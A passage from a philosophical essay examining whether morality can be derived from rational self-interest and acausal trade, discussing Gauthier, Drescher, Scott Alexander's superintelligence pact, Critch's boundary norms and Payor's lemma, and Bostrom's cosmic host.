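If half the population is constrained, two constrained maximisers must recognise each other more than three times as often as a cheat fools one of them. If only a tenth is constrained, they must do so more than eleven times as often. So if they recognise each other 90% of the time, cooperation can be sustained only if cheats succeed less than 30% of the time in the first population, and less than about 8% in the second. Cooperation is much easier to sustain with Drescher's payoffs of $99, $100, $1 and $0, because there is so much to gain from cooperating and so little to lose from being cheated. In a population that is half constrained, constrained maximisers then need to recognise each other only about 2% more often than cheats fool them.

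This model leaves out some mistakes, such as one constrained maximiser misreading another and defecting on her. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, repairs Gauthier's argument to allow for accidental exploitation but still finds it defective. The calculation treats r as fixed, which makes sense for a newcomer choosing a disposition among people whose dispositions won't change. Franssen suggests that the argument may apply only to such a newcomer, entering a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing at the same time, nobody can take the others' dispositions as given.

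The second step is also open to doubt. Suppose someone offers a woman a fortune to take a pill that will make her pay every bill twice. She has a good reason to take it, but it doesn't follow that paying twice is rational once she has the fortune. Gauthier needs a reason to think that keeping agreements is different.

Gauthier also has to say what the parties would agree to. He allows them to know their own talents and holdings, and has them compare their relative concessions. A party's relative concession is the share of her largest possible gain that she gives up, and Gauthier favours the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. In the previous section's unequal exchange between Ada's and Bo's civilisations, Ada can expect to gain at most about 1.6 units without making Bo worse off, and Bo can expect at most about 3 without making Ada worse off. Under Gauthier's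 rule, each gets half of their maximum gain, which happens when Ada devotes about 64% of her resources to Bo's good. Nash's bargaining solution gives the same share in this case, though the two rules often differ.

Parties who know how strong they are might use their strength to extract better terms. Gauthier therefore adapts an idea from John Locke and requires that nobody start bargaining with advantages she got by making others worse off. This makes the result look more like morality, but it raises a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes for all such theories. If a moral rule has to be in force before the bargaining starts, it is unclear how much of morality the bargain explains. In 2013 Gauthier dropped the framework of bargaining between maximisers and described rational people as cooperators who won't leave shared gains unclaimed.

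### What changes when nobody can be observed

Gauthier's argument requires other people to have evidence of one's disposition, such as one's face or record. Civilisations that never make contact have no such evidence. In narrow acausal trade, prediction replaces it, since a partner who can simulate an agent doesn't need to observe her. In broad acausal trade, it is enough that the agents resemble each other. In the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an evidential reasoner cooperates if the other player is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate given that she cooperates than given that she defects. She doesn't need to be able to spot cheats, or to acquire a disposition before acting on it.

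But this requires her to accept a non-causal theory of choice. Gauthier can give a causal reasoner a reason to become trustworthy, at least in his first step, because doing so causes other people to trust her. An acausal derivation can't rely on that causal benefit.

An example from David Hume, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but the neighbour won't help today because he expects no help in return tomorrow, when the first farmer's harvest will already be in. Hume's farmers work alone and lose their harvests. Among constrained maximisers, the farmer who has received help returns it. An evidential reasoner who updates on what she has seen may not, because the help she got is already certain and her choice is no longer evidence about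 it. Deriving the farmer's honesty from acausal reasoning requires something closer to updateless decision theory, or the view that Gary Drescher defends.

### From a raised hand to the golden rule

Drescher set out his derivation in his 2006 book *Good and Real* and summarised it in the talk discussed earlier. In the transcript, he begins with a computer simulation of a deterministic world, where an agent can move one way and get some fruit or move the other way and fall off a cliff. The program already determines which way the agent will go, but the agent still does better by working out what would happen in each case than by reasoning that the future is fixed and choosing is pointless. In a deterministic world, then, an agent can sensibly act for the sake of something it can't alter.

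Drescher then extends the point to the past. He describes a property that the universe has at a given moment if the laws of physics lead from its state at that moment to his right hand being raised a billion years later. If, on a whim, he wants the universe to have had this property a billion years ago, he only has to raise his hand. Doing so doesn't change the past or cause anything in it, but he has as much choice about that past fact as about raising his hand. If he kept his hand down because the past is over, he would be making the fatalist's mistake.

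In his view, Newcomb's problem is the same situation with money added. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the universe was earlier in a state that led her to do so, and the predictor saw this. She takes one box for the sake of a million dollars that she can't cause to be there.

The prisoner's dilemma has no predictor, so Drescher instead assumes that each player can find the correct answer and knows that the other can too. If one player were to cooperate after reasoning correctly, then cooperating would be the correct answer, and the other would cooperate as well. Each player can predict the other's choice by solving the problem, just as they could predict the other's answer to a sum by doing the sum themselves.

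Drescher's last step extends the argument beyond two players. As in Oesterheld's circle, the person a player helps needn't be the one who helps her. Drescher thinks she has reason to help even if she already knows that others have helped her, just as he would leave the thousand dollars even when he can see the million. She should therefore treat others as she would like people in her position to treat her, which is close to the golden rule. Her reason for doing so is still, in Drescher's words, "ultimately grounded in your own goals".

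The raised hand is the most secure part of Drescher's argument, because he defines the ancient property in terms of the hand. Nothing comparable links one player's choice to another's. Suppose defecting is the correct answer. If a player cooperated, we would naturally conclude that she had made a mistake and that the other player, who makes no mistakes, would still defect. Drescher can reply that she doesn't yet know which answer is correct. While she deliberates, she has to ask what would be true if each answer were correct, and cooperation comes out better. A causal reasoner will say that this is the wrong question, because only what she can bring about matters.

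Drescher admits in the talk that he has no theory of the "would be-if" relation he relies on, which the book calls a subjunctive relation. In a 2009 review titled *Good and Real*, the Bayesian Investor blogger finds this relation the least convincing part of Drescher's case. He accepts Drescher's conclusions about Newcomb's problem and morality, but can't see why the relation should count for more than a correlation unless it is causal. He would rather say that taking one box causes the money to be there, in an unfamiliar sense of "causes".

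### Players who are only partly alike

Drescher's argument assumes perfect rationality, so in the talk he calls it an open question whether a weaker relation between the choices of ordinary people would still justify cooperating, though he hopes it would. This is a large gap in a theory of morality, because no one we have moral obligations to is perfectly rational.

*Notes on "Can you control the past"* argues that two people can make matching choices in a simple dilemma without having identical minds. They only need to use the same decision procedure, which is a much smaller part of a mind. A person's twin in this sense might have different memories and tastes, and would behave differently in almost everything else.

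Suppose there is a probability s that the other player uses the same procedure as she does, and that otherwise his choice has nothing to do with hers. The decision correlation is then s. With Drescher's payoffs, she should cooperate if s is at least a little over 1%. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, s has to exceed one half. A value that high may be reasonable for two people who have studied the same decision theory, but it is much less so for two strangers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real twins cooperate in prisoner's dilemma experiments more often than strangers do, but there seems to be no suggestion that they reason in this way, so the experiments don't settle the matter.

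Even if someone closed the gap, the result would be a golden rule with exceptions. A player would owe less to people whose choices were less correlated with hers, and nothing to those whose correlation fell below the threshold. Indirect help reduces this problem, since the person she helps needn't be like her, but her duties would still depend on how many people think as she does. Most of us don't think the duty to keep a promise is weaker when the other person makes decisions in an unusual way.

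### Alexander's road from selfishness to utilitarianism

While Drescher derives a general attitude to other people, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) tries to derive a complete moral theory, and something like a god, in *The Hour I First Believed*. He published the essay on April Fools' Day and joked that atheists should speculate about God only on that date, so they can say they were kidding. It is hard to tell how much of the essay he believed. The argument is still worth examining because it starts with agents who may care only about paperclips and ends with utilitarianism.

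It uses two ideas not yet discussed, the first of which is merging values. Imagine that humans build a machine that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. When the two meet, they could fight, but if both can predict that the paperclip machine has a 60% chance of winning, fighting only wastes resources. Alexander suggests that they could instead rewrite themselves as a single machine that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. He calls this a values handshake.

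Suppose the two machines are contesting 200 tons of ore. Half of it yields two paperclips or one thumbtack per ton, and the other half yields one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If they fight and nothing is destroyed, the expected result is 180 paperclips for one machine and 120 thumbtacks for the other. Dividing each kind of ore 60–40 would give the same figures. A merged machine that values a paperclip at 0.6 and a thumbtack at 0.4 would make paperclips from the first half and thumbtacks from the second. That produces 200 of each, which is better for both original machines.

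But this way of mixing values doesn't always work. If every ton yielded one paperclip or one thumbtack, the merged machine would make only paperclips, since they have a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4. The thumbtack machine would refuse to merge on these terms, because it would get no thumbtacks, whereas fighting would give it an expected 80. The machines could agree to divide the output 60–40 instead, but they would then no longer be maximising a fixed weighted sum of what they wanted. Utilitarians maximise a sum of this kind, with equal weights.

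The other new idea is the counterfactual mugging. In Alexander's version, God tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he gives a woman $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid him $5 had it landed heads. His predictions are always right. The coin lands heads, and he asks her for the $5.

Her money will now buy nothing, and most people wouldn't pay. But before the toss, with a fair coin, the policy of paying was worth

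½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $5 = $499,997.50,

while the policy of refusing was worth nothing. God doesn't need to be infallible either. If he is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't, paying is the better policy as long as he is right more than 50.00025% of the time. An evidential reasoner who has seen the coin land heads keeps her $5, because her choice can't be evidence about a million dollars that she already knows she won't get. An updateless reasoner pays. Someone designing a machine that might later face the offer would want it to pay too.

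Alexander sees a similarity to Rawls's veil of ignorance. A poor man might tell a rich woman that chance decided which of them would be rich, and that if it had gone the other way, he would have helped her if he had predicted that she would help him now. If a gift would lower her welfare by one unit and raise his by five, and each had an even chance of being in either position, a policy of giving would be worth two units to each of them on average. Alexander admits that he is ignoring some complications, such as whether the poor man can predict what she would do.

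Put together, his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Every mathematically possible universe exists, and in those with life a superintelligence eventually takes control.
2. Superintelligences can work out what others exist in other universes and what those others would agree to.
3. By its own standards, each does better by merging its values with the others' than by staying out or by bargaining over one exchange at a time. So they all join a single pact.
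4. A member that would pay in the counterfactual mugging would also give weaker members more weight than their strength could win them, because it might have been weak itself.
5. On these terms, the pact will maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join.
6. Maximising total utility is what morality requires, as utilitarians believe.
7. So all the superintelligences, whatever they wanted to begin with, will do what morality requires.

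### Where the argument can fail

The first premise is a claim in physics and metaphysics that few people would accept without much more argument. Alexander takes it from Tegmark, who holds that universes are mathematical structures and that all consistent ones exist. A weaker premise would probably be enough for the pact, such as one very large universe with many superintelligences in it.

The third premise is open to question. Alexander says that every sane superintelligence should join, but Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of comments on the essay, points out that a machine built on causal decision theory won't necessarily turn itself into one that trades acausally. Its universe might then remain outside the pact, and the members would have no reason to care about it. There may also be more than one pact, since two superintelligences might merge only with each other.

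The fourth premise supplies most of the moral content. Without it, a member's weight depends on its power, which few people would call impartial. Alexander says only that the superintelligences "might" see things this way. The mugging involves a real coin with known odds, but a strong superintelligence has no similar coin and must decide which facts about itself could have been different. Its answer depends on how much ignorance it imagines.

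If the paperclip machine imagines that it might have been weak, it has reason to favour a rule that protects weak members, but only as insurance for paperclips. To treat all values alike, it would have to imagine that it might have wanted something else, which Armstrong's stipulation rules out. It could reasonably say that an agent who wanted thumbtacks would have been a different agent, and that it doesn't care how such an agent would have fared. Issawiki adds the case of a superintelligence whose values would have left it weak in any universe, perhaps because it wants to leave resources unused. No strong agent could have been in its place, so no one has a reason to protect it, even as insurance.

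People who use veil arguments also disagree about what follows from them. According to Issawiki, Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, uses them to conclude that we might care less about "astronomical waste", the loss of all the future lives that space could support. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses them to give more weight to views that focus on the long-term future, because those views get relatively little attention now.

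Rawls didn't think his veil led to utilitarianism. Suppose people behind it choose between a society in which half of them get 100 units of advantage and half get 10, and one in which everybody gets 50. Someone who assumes she has an equal chance of being anyone will prefer the first, since its average is 55. Harsanyi used this reasoning to defend utilitarianism. Rawls denied that people behind the veil should rely on such probabilities, and thought they would choose the society whose worst position is best, which here is the second. So one could accept Alexander's comparison with the veil and still reject his sixth premise.

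"Utility" may have different meanings in the fifth and sixth premises. A paperclip machine can have a utility function even if it feels nothing, but many utilitarians use the word to mean something like happiness or freedom from suffering. On their view, satisfying an unconscious machine's desire for paperclips adds no utility. A utilitarian who counts every satisfied preference could accept the premise, but she would also have to accept an obligation to make paperclips. The weight given to each entity matters too. Issawiki notes that if all entities count equally, those that multiply fastest get the largest share of the multiverse.

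Animals and most people will never control a universe, but Alexander gives three reasons why the pact's members would look after them. First, altruistic species will have created some of the members. Second, a species that is weak now may later build a superintelligence, which can make kind treatment of its creators a condition of joining. Third, individuals can do what the members want in places the members can't reach, in return for help elsewhere. The last two reasons depend on bargains. A species of fish that will never build anything can't make either bargain, so it has to rely on some other species having cared about fish.

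### Two problems or one?

Drescher's derivation depends on treating the prisoner's dilemma like Newcomb's problem, which Dai thought was a fatal flaw. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor tries to match the agent's choice and has no interest in fooling her. But in the prisoner's dilemma, each player would like the other to cooperate while she defects, so each has a reason to look for a way of thinking that the other won't share. That incentive alone could end the similarity between them.

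The Prisoners' Dilemma has no predictor, but Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* counts this difference among the "inessential trappings". Lewis reasons that, in a dilemma with Newcomb's stakes, the other prisoner's cooperation corresponds to the million in the opaque box, and someone who thinks as a prisoner does can predict her choice about as well as a machine would. Woodward's *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (2006) rejects this equivalence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez among others who think the two puzzles differ significantly.

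Lewis's argument would give Drescher only limited help. Lewis thought it rational to take both boxes, so for him the equivalence was a reason to defect. The argument also doesn't remove Dai's worry about players who try to outwit their twins. One reply is to treat the search for a way to defect as a kind of defection. A player who starts looking has evidence that her twin has started too, so she does better not to look. Oesterheld says much the same about players who look for rules that would exclude others. The reply is convincing for close copies but less so for people, who may differ in how hard they look and in what they find.

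### A law that nobody would recognise

According to Issawiki, it is plausible that many superintelligences will come to follow one universal law, but that law will probably look mostly alien to us. Many civilisations may fail to give their machines the values they intended. The pact between superintelligences would then average over those mistakes, and might promote something that has little to do with kindness or justice. Alexander says that the pact requires nothing of us except to be good people. Whether he is right depends on what most superintelligences want, which we cannot observe.

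A defender might answer that strange content doesn't count against a moral law. Considerate people often help others with projects they find pointless, and if vast numbers of beings love thumbtacks, perhaps we should care more about thumbtacks. This is plausible if the beings can be happy or disappointed. It is harder to accept if they are unconscious machines with the wrong goals, because we would then have to neglect creatures who suffer for the sake of machines that don't mind either way. The defender could restrict the pact to conscious beings, but a paperclip machine would have no reason of its own to accept the restriction, so the defender would be assuming a moral judgement that she had promised to derive.

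### The honest shopkeeper

Even if all of these difficulties could be overcome, one might still doubt that the result was morality. In his *Groundwork* of 1785, Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else because honesty is good for business. Kant finds no moral worth in his conduct, because he does what duty requires out of self-interest. H. A. Prichard made a related complaint about moral philosophy as a whole in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912). If someone asks why she ought to keep her promises, showing her that keeping them is to her advantage may make her want to keep them, but it doesn't show that she ought to.

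Both points apply to Gauthier and to Drescher, whose agents treat others well for the sake of their own goals. Anita Superson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, observes that Gauthier answers the sceptic who asks why she should be moral, but not the one who says that acting morally is enough and that her motives are her own affair. An acausal reason for charging fair prices is even further from a moral motive, since the shopkeeper would be thinking about distant shopkeepers and not about the child in front of him.

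Gauthier could reply that self-interest gave the shopkeeper a reason to become an honest man, and an honest man doesn't calculate at each sale whether honesty is profitable. But the honesty Gauthier recommends is conditional. A constrained maximiser is fair to people who are disposed to be fair to him and who have something to offer, and the child may not meet both conditions.

The values handshake does better on this point. After the merger, the paperclip machine has rewritten itself to want thumbtacks for their own sake, rather than for the sake of paperclips. A shopkeeper who changed himself in the same way would really care about the child, so Kant's complaint about his motive would no longer apply. Prichard's complaint might still apply. The new machine values thumbtacks because its rival had a 40% chance of winning a war. If the chance had been zero, the machine would have had no reason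 to merge and wouldn't value thumbtacks at all. It is hard to believe that a child's claims could depend on anything like that.

Philosophers who think that all reasons come from what an agent cares about can answer differently. For them, Prichard is asking for something that doesn't exist. They can call cruelty wrong and mean that they care about its victims, but this gives no reason to an agent who doesn't share that concern. If acausal trade gave even that agent a reason to refrain from cruelty, they could appeal to it, and they might accept the result as morality. Prichard would reply that this explains how sparing the victim benefits her but doesn't answer her question of why she ought to do it.

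## The view that shared norms matter more than bargains

In his 2023 post *acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about cooperation between computer programs, argues that a civilisation should ask which norms nearly all civilisations could accept. He thinks people have long been asking roughly this question and calling it moral philosophy. He thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on terms between particular partners, such as those Alexander's machines settle by estimating who would win a war between them.

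Critch disputes the method in a familiar story about two civilisations that reach a deal by simulating each other. One cares about animals and the other about beautiful paperclips, so the first makes some paperclips and the second gives some animals happy lives. He agrees that such civilisations could have something to offer each other, but simulating each other in full leads to the same infinite regress as Ann and Ben's predictions. A proof about the other civilisation can be short, because it can refer to the other's reasoning without carrying it out.

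Critch also thinks dealing with one partner at a time is inefficient. Suppose one civilisation in a million wants green triangles, while nine in ten want strangers to leave them alone. Leaving strangers alone would then satisfy 900,000 times as many possible partners as making triangles. Critch therefore recommends working out what the "acausal economy" as a whole values and supplying that.

Civilisations can also agree on rules about which exchanges are acceptable. They might avoid deals that harm outsiders, or refuse to help anyone who makes such deals. If enough civilisations withheld help from anyone they expected to trade in torture, Oesterheld's sadists might lose more by cooperating than they gained. But those civilisations would have to care about the slaves and be able to predict what the sadists do.

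One reader of the post wondered whether this view was the same as ECL, which doesn't need simulations either. The two overlap but can lead to different choices, because Oesterheld's cooperators maximise a weighted sum of everyone's values, while Critch's follow rules. For example, a rule against entering people's homes uninvited can forbid an act that would increase the sum.

### Payor's lemma

Agreeing on a norm can look circular too, since each civilisation will follow it only if the others will. The programs that Barasz and colleagues studied avoid this circularity by using Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under this theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. One of the programs, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, and two FairBots cooperate with each other.

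Critch (2016) showed that such cooperation is still possible when programs have limited resources for finding proofs. Some earlier designs relied on checking whether two programs were equal, so a trivial difference between the programs could prevent cooperation. Critch's programs don't need information about how their opponents are built.

Critch now prefers a simpler result by James Payor, which he explains in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) using a group of people who may or may not cooperate. Let x be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates, let □x mean that the group verifies x by logic, and let → mean "if … then". Critch calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that everyone cooperates once the group has verified that they will. Groups can be untrustworthy in this sense, because a verifier can have bugs and people can misunderstand themselves.

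According to Payor's lemma, if one can prove □(□x → x) → x, then one can prove x. In words, if a group is sure to cooperate once it has verified its own trustworthiness, then it will cooperate. The proof assumes that the group can verify anything provable by logic, and that if it verifies both "if p then q" and p, it also verifies q.

| Line | In symbols | In words | Why it holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
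| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. | If x is true, "if □x then x" is true as well. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | If the group verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. | Line 1 and the two rules |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | If the group is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. | This is the lemma's assumption. |
| 4 | □x → x | The group is trustworthy. | Lines 2 and 3 |
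| 5 | □(□x → x) | The group is verifiably trustworthy. | Line 4 and the first rule |
| 6 | x | The group cooperates. | Lines 3 and 5 |

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch applies the lemma to three agents, each with its own proof system. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that all three would cooperate if an argument for general cooperation convinced them all. Together, these dispositions give line 3 for the whole group, and the rest of the proof follows. No agent has to work out what Ann thinks Ben thinks Ann will do. The proof takes about six lines, compared with about eighteen for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

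### What the lemma leaves open

Payor's lemma removes one objection to acausal agreement, that it must involve an endless chain of predictions, but it doesn't determine what to agree on. The proof works for any x, including "everyone keeps left", "everyone keeps right" and "everyone helps the sadists". Line 3 is the assumption that the group is already disposed to act on one of these.

A comment on *Comparing Payor & Löb* similarly argues that if x is bad, bringing it about because one believes it will happen is a harmful kind of fatalism, so the agents have to judge separately whether x is good. The comment compares the lemma to an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay for a project only if enough others promise too. Such a contract can get a bridge built, but the signers have to decide for themselves whether they want one.

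The agents also need to have the same x in mind. *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out that Critch's strategy requires cooperation to be defined in advance. The prisoner's dilemma supplies a definition, but distant civilisations would have to arrive at the same norm independently before they could prove anything about whether the others would follow it.

It is also unclear why an agent would want the disposition that the lemma requires. One reader of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* noticed that Critch's agents would cooperate even if they proved that no argument for cooperation existed, which looks self-destructive. The reply was that this can't happen, because no consistent system can prove that a statement has no proof of any length. The same reply defends the general idea by arguing that when Alice sees that Bob's decision depends on what he expects of her, she should realise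 her choice will determine what he finds when he reasons about her. A functional decision theorist would accept this argument, but a causal decision theorist wouldn't.

The logic doesn't settle that dispute, because its "if" is too weak. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* notes that "if she cooperates, he cooperates" counts as true whenever he cooperates, even if his choice has nothing to do with hers.

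Real civilisations would have only uncertain beliefs about one another, and Löb's theorem is hard to extend to such beliefs. The theorem says that if you can prove that a proof of x would imply x, then you can prove x. But someone can be almost sure that her belief about tomorrow's rain is accurate and still think rain unlikely. Payor's lemma looks more promising because it needs only the two simple rules. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* offers a version for probabilities, though its author later called the post's framing "somewhat confused".

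Payor added in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* that allowing proofs of any length makes the model less realistic, since agents have limited time to think. His approach may also be less new than it looked. According to *Is there only one FairBot?*, his condition for cooperating is equivalent to the one that defines the original FairBot.

### Moral philosophy as a search for norms

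Critch thinks moral reflection has a similar structure. A person who wonders whether to support a norm can ask whether beings who thought about this same question would support it, and then whether they would also obey it. Both questions refer to themselves, but he expects them to have answers for the same reason that Payor's proof comes to an end. He says moral philosophers and applied ethicists spend most of their time on something very roughly like this, and that many ordinary human values probably came from it.

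He claims only a resemblance, and he accepts that many moral philosophers would reject his description of what they do. The lemma gives the resemblance limited support. Its six-line proof takes x as fixed and assumes agents who are already disposed to act on x. That is little evidence that people will agree when they are still deciding what x should be, and centuries of moral philosophy have produced plenty of disagreement.

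Critch deliberately leaves open whether civilisations that converge on a norm would value it as a means or as an end. He expects that, for any popular norm, some beings would keep it because it serves their other goals and others would care about it for its own sake. Evolution and discussion can also turn means into ends over time, or the reverse. So a paperclip maximiser could follow a norm only as a practical way to coexist with others, while another civilisation follows the same norm as a moral principle.

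### Why boundaries?

Critch's best guess is that the norms concern boundaries. He uses "boundary" to mean anything that roughly separates causes on one side from causes on the other, in physical space or in something more abstract. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall, a lasting separation between two social groups and a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side.

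He has two reasons for this guess. Living things couldn't exist or function without boundaries, so almost any being able to think about norms has a stake in boundaries. Boundaries are also easy to identify. A fence's location doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a person who thinks about a norm against climbing over it can easily imagine many others thinking about the same norm. This makes the norm a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to notice it too. A norm of following each season's fashions lacks this advantage, which Critch thinks is why many people find it shallow.

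He extends the idea to minds and civilisations. Someone allowed to influence another person's beliefs should give that person beliefs that are true and helpful. Aliens should get some form of consent from us before they visit Earth, and civilisations that could never visit should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves.

This would protect some creatures that have nothing to trade, such as the fish that could make no bargain in Alexander's pact, because they still have skins. But bacteria have membranes too, and few people think we need their consent to kill them with antibiotics. Boundaries can also conflict. A fence that keeps out burglars also keeps out neighbours who want to protect a child from a violent father. Critch could answer that the child's skin matters more than the father's fence, and most people would agree, but that answer relies on a view about which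 boundaries matter most. Boundaries alone also don't seem to give anyone a duty to help a stranger, although Critch includes charity and mercy among the values that acausal reasoning supports.

### Why not merge values instead?

Wei Dai asked Critch why civilisations would settle on norms when each could work out its ultimate values, write them down as a utility function and merge it with everyone else's, much as Alexander's machines do. Critch replied that merging leaves a civilisation vulnerable, so it would first need rules about whether to merge, how far and by what formula. It would also have to guard against partners who had exaggerated their preferences to get more out of the merger. He thinks this makes boundaries more fundamental than utilities.

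The formula can matter a great deal. When each of their 200 tons of ore can become one paperclip or one thumbtack, Alexander's machines make only paperclips if they maximise the sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If they instead maximise the product

p^0.6 × t^0.4,

where p and t are the numbers of paperclips and thumbtacks, they make 120 paperclips and 80 thumbtacks. Now suppose the thumbtack machine had rewritten itself before the merger to value every thumbtack ten times as much. In the sum, each thumbtack now counts for 4 and each paperclip for 0.6, so the machines make only thumbtacks. The product still gives 120 and 80. Critch cites a remark by Scott Garrabrant that adding utilities is like having no boundary between the parties, while multiplying them is like having one.

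This is a good reason to think that norms would come before mergers, but not that they would replace them. Two countries need a treaty before they can unite, but the treaty doesn't prevent them from uniting. Critch adds that a single utility function for everyone would have to withstand any group of civilisations that merged to oppose it, which again involves managing boundaries. Even so, a union that passed this test would pursue its merged values, so Critch's norms would have led to Dai's alternative.

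### Norms that depend on facts we do not know

Human moral philosophy reflects human circumstances, and other civilisations may face conditions that nobody here has imagined. If most minds in the universe found a certain musical interval unbearable, they might share a norm against playing it. We would then be breaking that norm every day without knowing, and even careful moral reflection on Earth would not reveal it.

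Critch has a partial answer. He thinks nearly everyone would also want a norm against making norms impossible to discover in the time allowed, so others would probably be somewhat patient with latecomers. He also encourages readers to take their time and consider rejecting norms of this kind if they don't like them. But civilisations that already know the norms would gain little by being patient, unless they imagine they might have been latecomers themselves.

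We don't know whom the norms would protect either. People usually have reason to treat others well partly because others could hurt them, and a very powerful civilisation has less to fear. It might also regard humans as too primitive to count, or conclude from the way we treat animals that we had already broken the rules. So even a paperclip maximiser that kept every shared norm might not be kind to us. Critch also doubts that AI systems would automatically discover the norms and obey them, given how often people treat each other badly.

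### Bostrom's cosmic host

Critch asks what civilisations could agree to, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what we would owe to an agreement that already exists. His draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) defines the cosmic host as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because one could exist in several independent ways. The universe may be infinite or at least very large, there may be many universes, we may be in a simulation, or a religion may be right.

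Bostrom describes several ways the members could come to share norms, though they needn't share any and might even be in conflict. Advanced societies might develop similar values, or members that meet might negotiate. Members that never meet might model one another and base their choices on what they expect the others to choose, which would be acausal trade in the narrow sense.

The host could influence us in the same way. A member might be unable to reach Earth but control a region that we care about, and what it does there could depend on what it predicts we will do here. Respecting cosmic norms may therefore serve our own interests, which is the same reason decision theory gives a paperclip maximiser to respect them. But Bostrom adds that the host might judge how we reach our decisions as well as the decisions themselves, and might disapprove of game theory as a method. In that case, an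 agent who obeyed the norms only because she had calculated that obedience served her interests would be violating one of them.

### Three moral grounds

Bostrom also gives three possible grounds for a moral reason to respect cosmic norms, which he calls constitutive, derivative and epistemic. Each implies a different relation between acausal trade and ethics.

The constitutive ground is that cosmic norms are part of what morality is. This draws on *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom 2022), also a draft, which identifies a society's moral norms with the rules that would describe how its members praise and blame if their responses were slightly idealised. Suppose a town condemns a baker for poisoning his customers, when in fact the river made them ill. The condemnation rests on a factual mistake, so the baker hasn't broken any of the town's norms. Bostrom compares such norms to grammar. Whether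 an English sentence is grammatical depends on how English speakers use the language, even though they often make mistakes and may be unable to state the rules.

Communities can contain smaller communities, as a country contains towns and towns contain families, and each can have its own norms. The cosmic host would set the largest community's norms, which Bostrom calls "higher morality". If the host's members reached those norms by modelling one another, then acausal agreement would be part of what makes acts right or wrong. Explanations of right and wrong would then reduce in part to explanations of that agreement, though only at the highest level of morality.

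Bostrom raises the worry that, on this account, the weak may have no protection if powerful actors have the most influence on the norms that determine what is right. The draft on the cosmic host lists several ways of dividing influence over cosmic norms, including one vote per person, one per civilisation and one per joule of energy. Under the last rule, a civilisation with twice the energy would have twice the say in what is right. The draft also warns us not to insist on whichever rule seems fairest to us.

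He replies that powerful groups sometimes adopt norms that protect the weak, perhaps because some of their members are altruists or because an elite needed popular support against its rivals. He also considers the case where our society had adopted the norm "might makes right". Our word "wrong" may refer to what our actual norms forbid, even when we talk about imaginary societies. If so, oppressing the powerless would still have been wrong in that society. But this reply makes higher morality harder to defend, because if our own norms fix what we mean by "wrong", we need to explain how distant strangers' norms could be part of that meaning. Bostrom's best answer may be that people sometimes challenge a local rule by appealing to a higher one. He admits that such a challenge will probably fail if it asks people to change their views by more than a little.

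The derivative ground relies on moral principles we already accept. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger has a moral reason to leave it open even if she is strong enough to close it. Visitors should follow the rules of the house, even rules that seem odd to them. Bostrom suggests that we may owe the host similar consideration. On this view, acausal norms matter because ordinary morality tells us to cooperate or defer, so if either reduces to the other, acausal trade reduces to morality. Ordinary morality also limits what the host can ask of us, just as a guest who follows the house rules needn't help her host beat his dog.

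On the epistemic ground, what is right doesn't depend on what anyone wants or agrees to, but the host probably knows more about it than we do. Its members would surpass us in almost every other field of knowledge, and Bostrom sees no reason to expect humans to be unusually reliable about morality. A patient trusts a doctor for a similar reason, though the doctor's diagnosis doesn't cause the illness. On this view, morality and the host's norms are separate things, and the norms are at most evidence about morality.

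The strength of the evidence depends on where the norms came from. If civilisations with very different histories reached the same moral view independently, their agreement would be strong evidence for it. But if they reached it by bargaining, it might show only what each could get the others to accept. So the more the host's norms result from acausal trade, the less the epistemic ground supports following them.

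The grounds lead to different conduct if the norms are bad. Suppose the host required us to torment animals. On the constitutive ground, higher morality would require it, even if our local norms forbade it. On the derivative ground, we should refuse, because courtesy doesn't extend that far. On the epistemic ground, we would have to decide whether the host had seen something we had missed or was a worse judge of morality than we thought. For someone with only the prudential reason, the decision would depend on the penalty for refusing.

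### The assumptions behind the cosmic host

Bostrom's argument requires five assumptions beyond the existence of advanced civilisations. Some of those civilisations must be rational in a sense we would recognise, be able to coordinate over enormous distances, and have stable preferences about regions they don't control. These preferences must give us moral or prudential reasons, and someone here, perhaps a future superintelligence, must be able to discover what the preferences are. A person who assigned each assumption an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all five together about a 33% chance.

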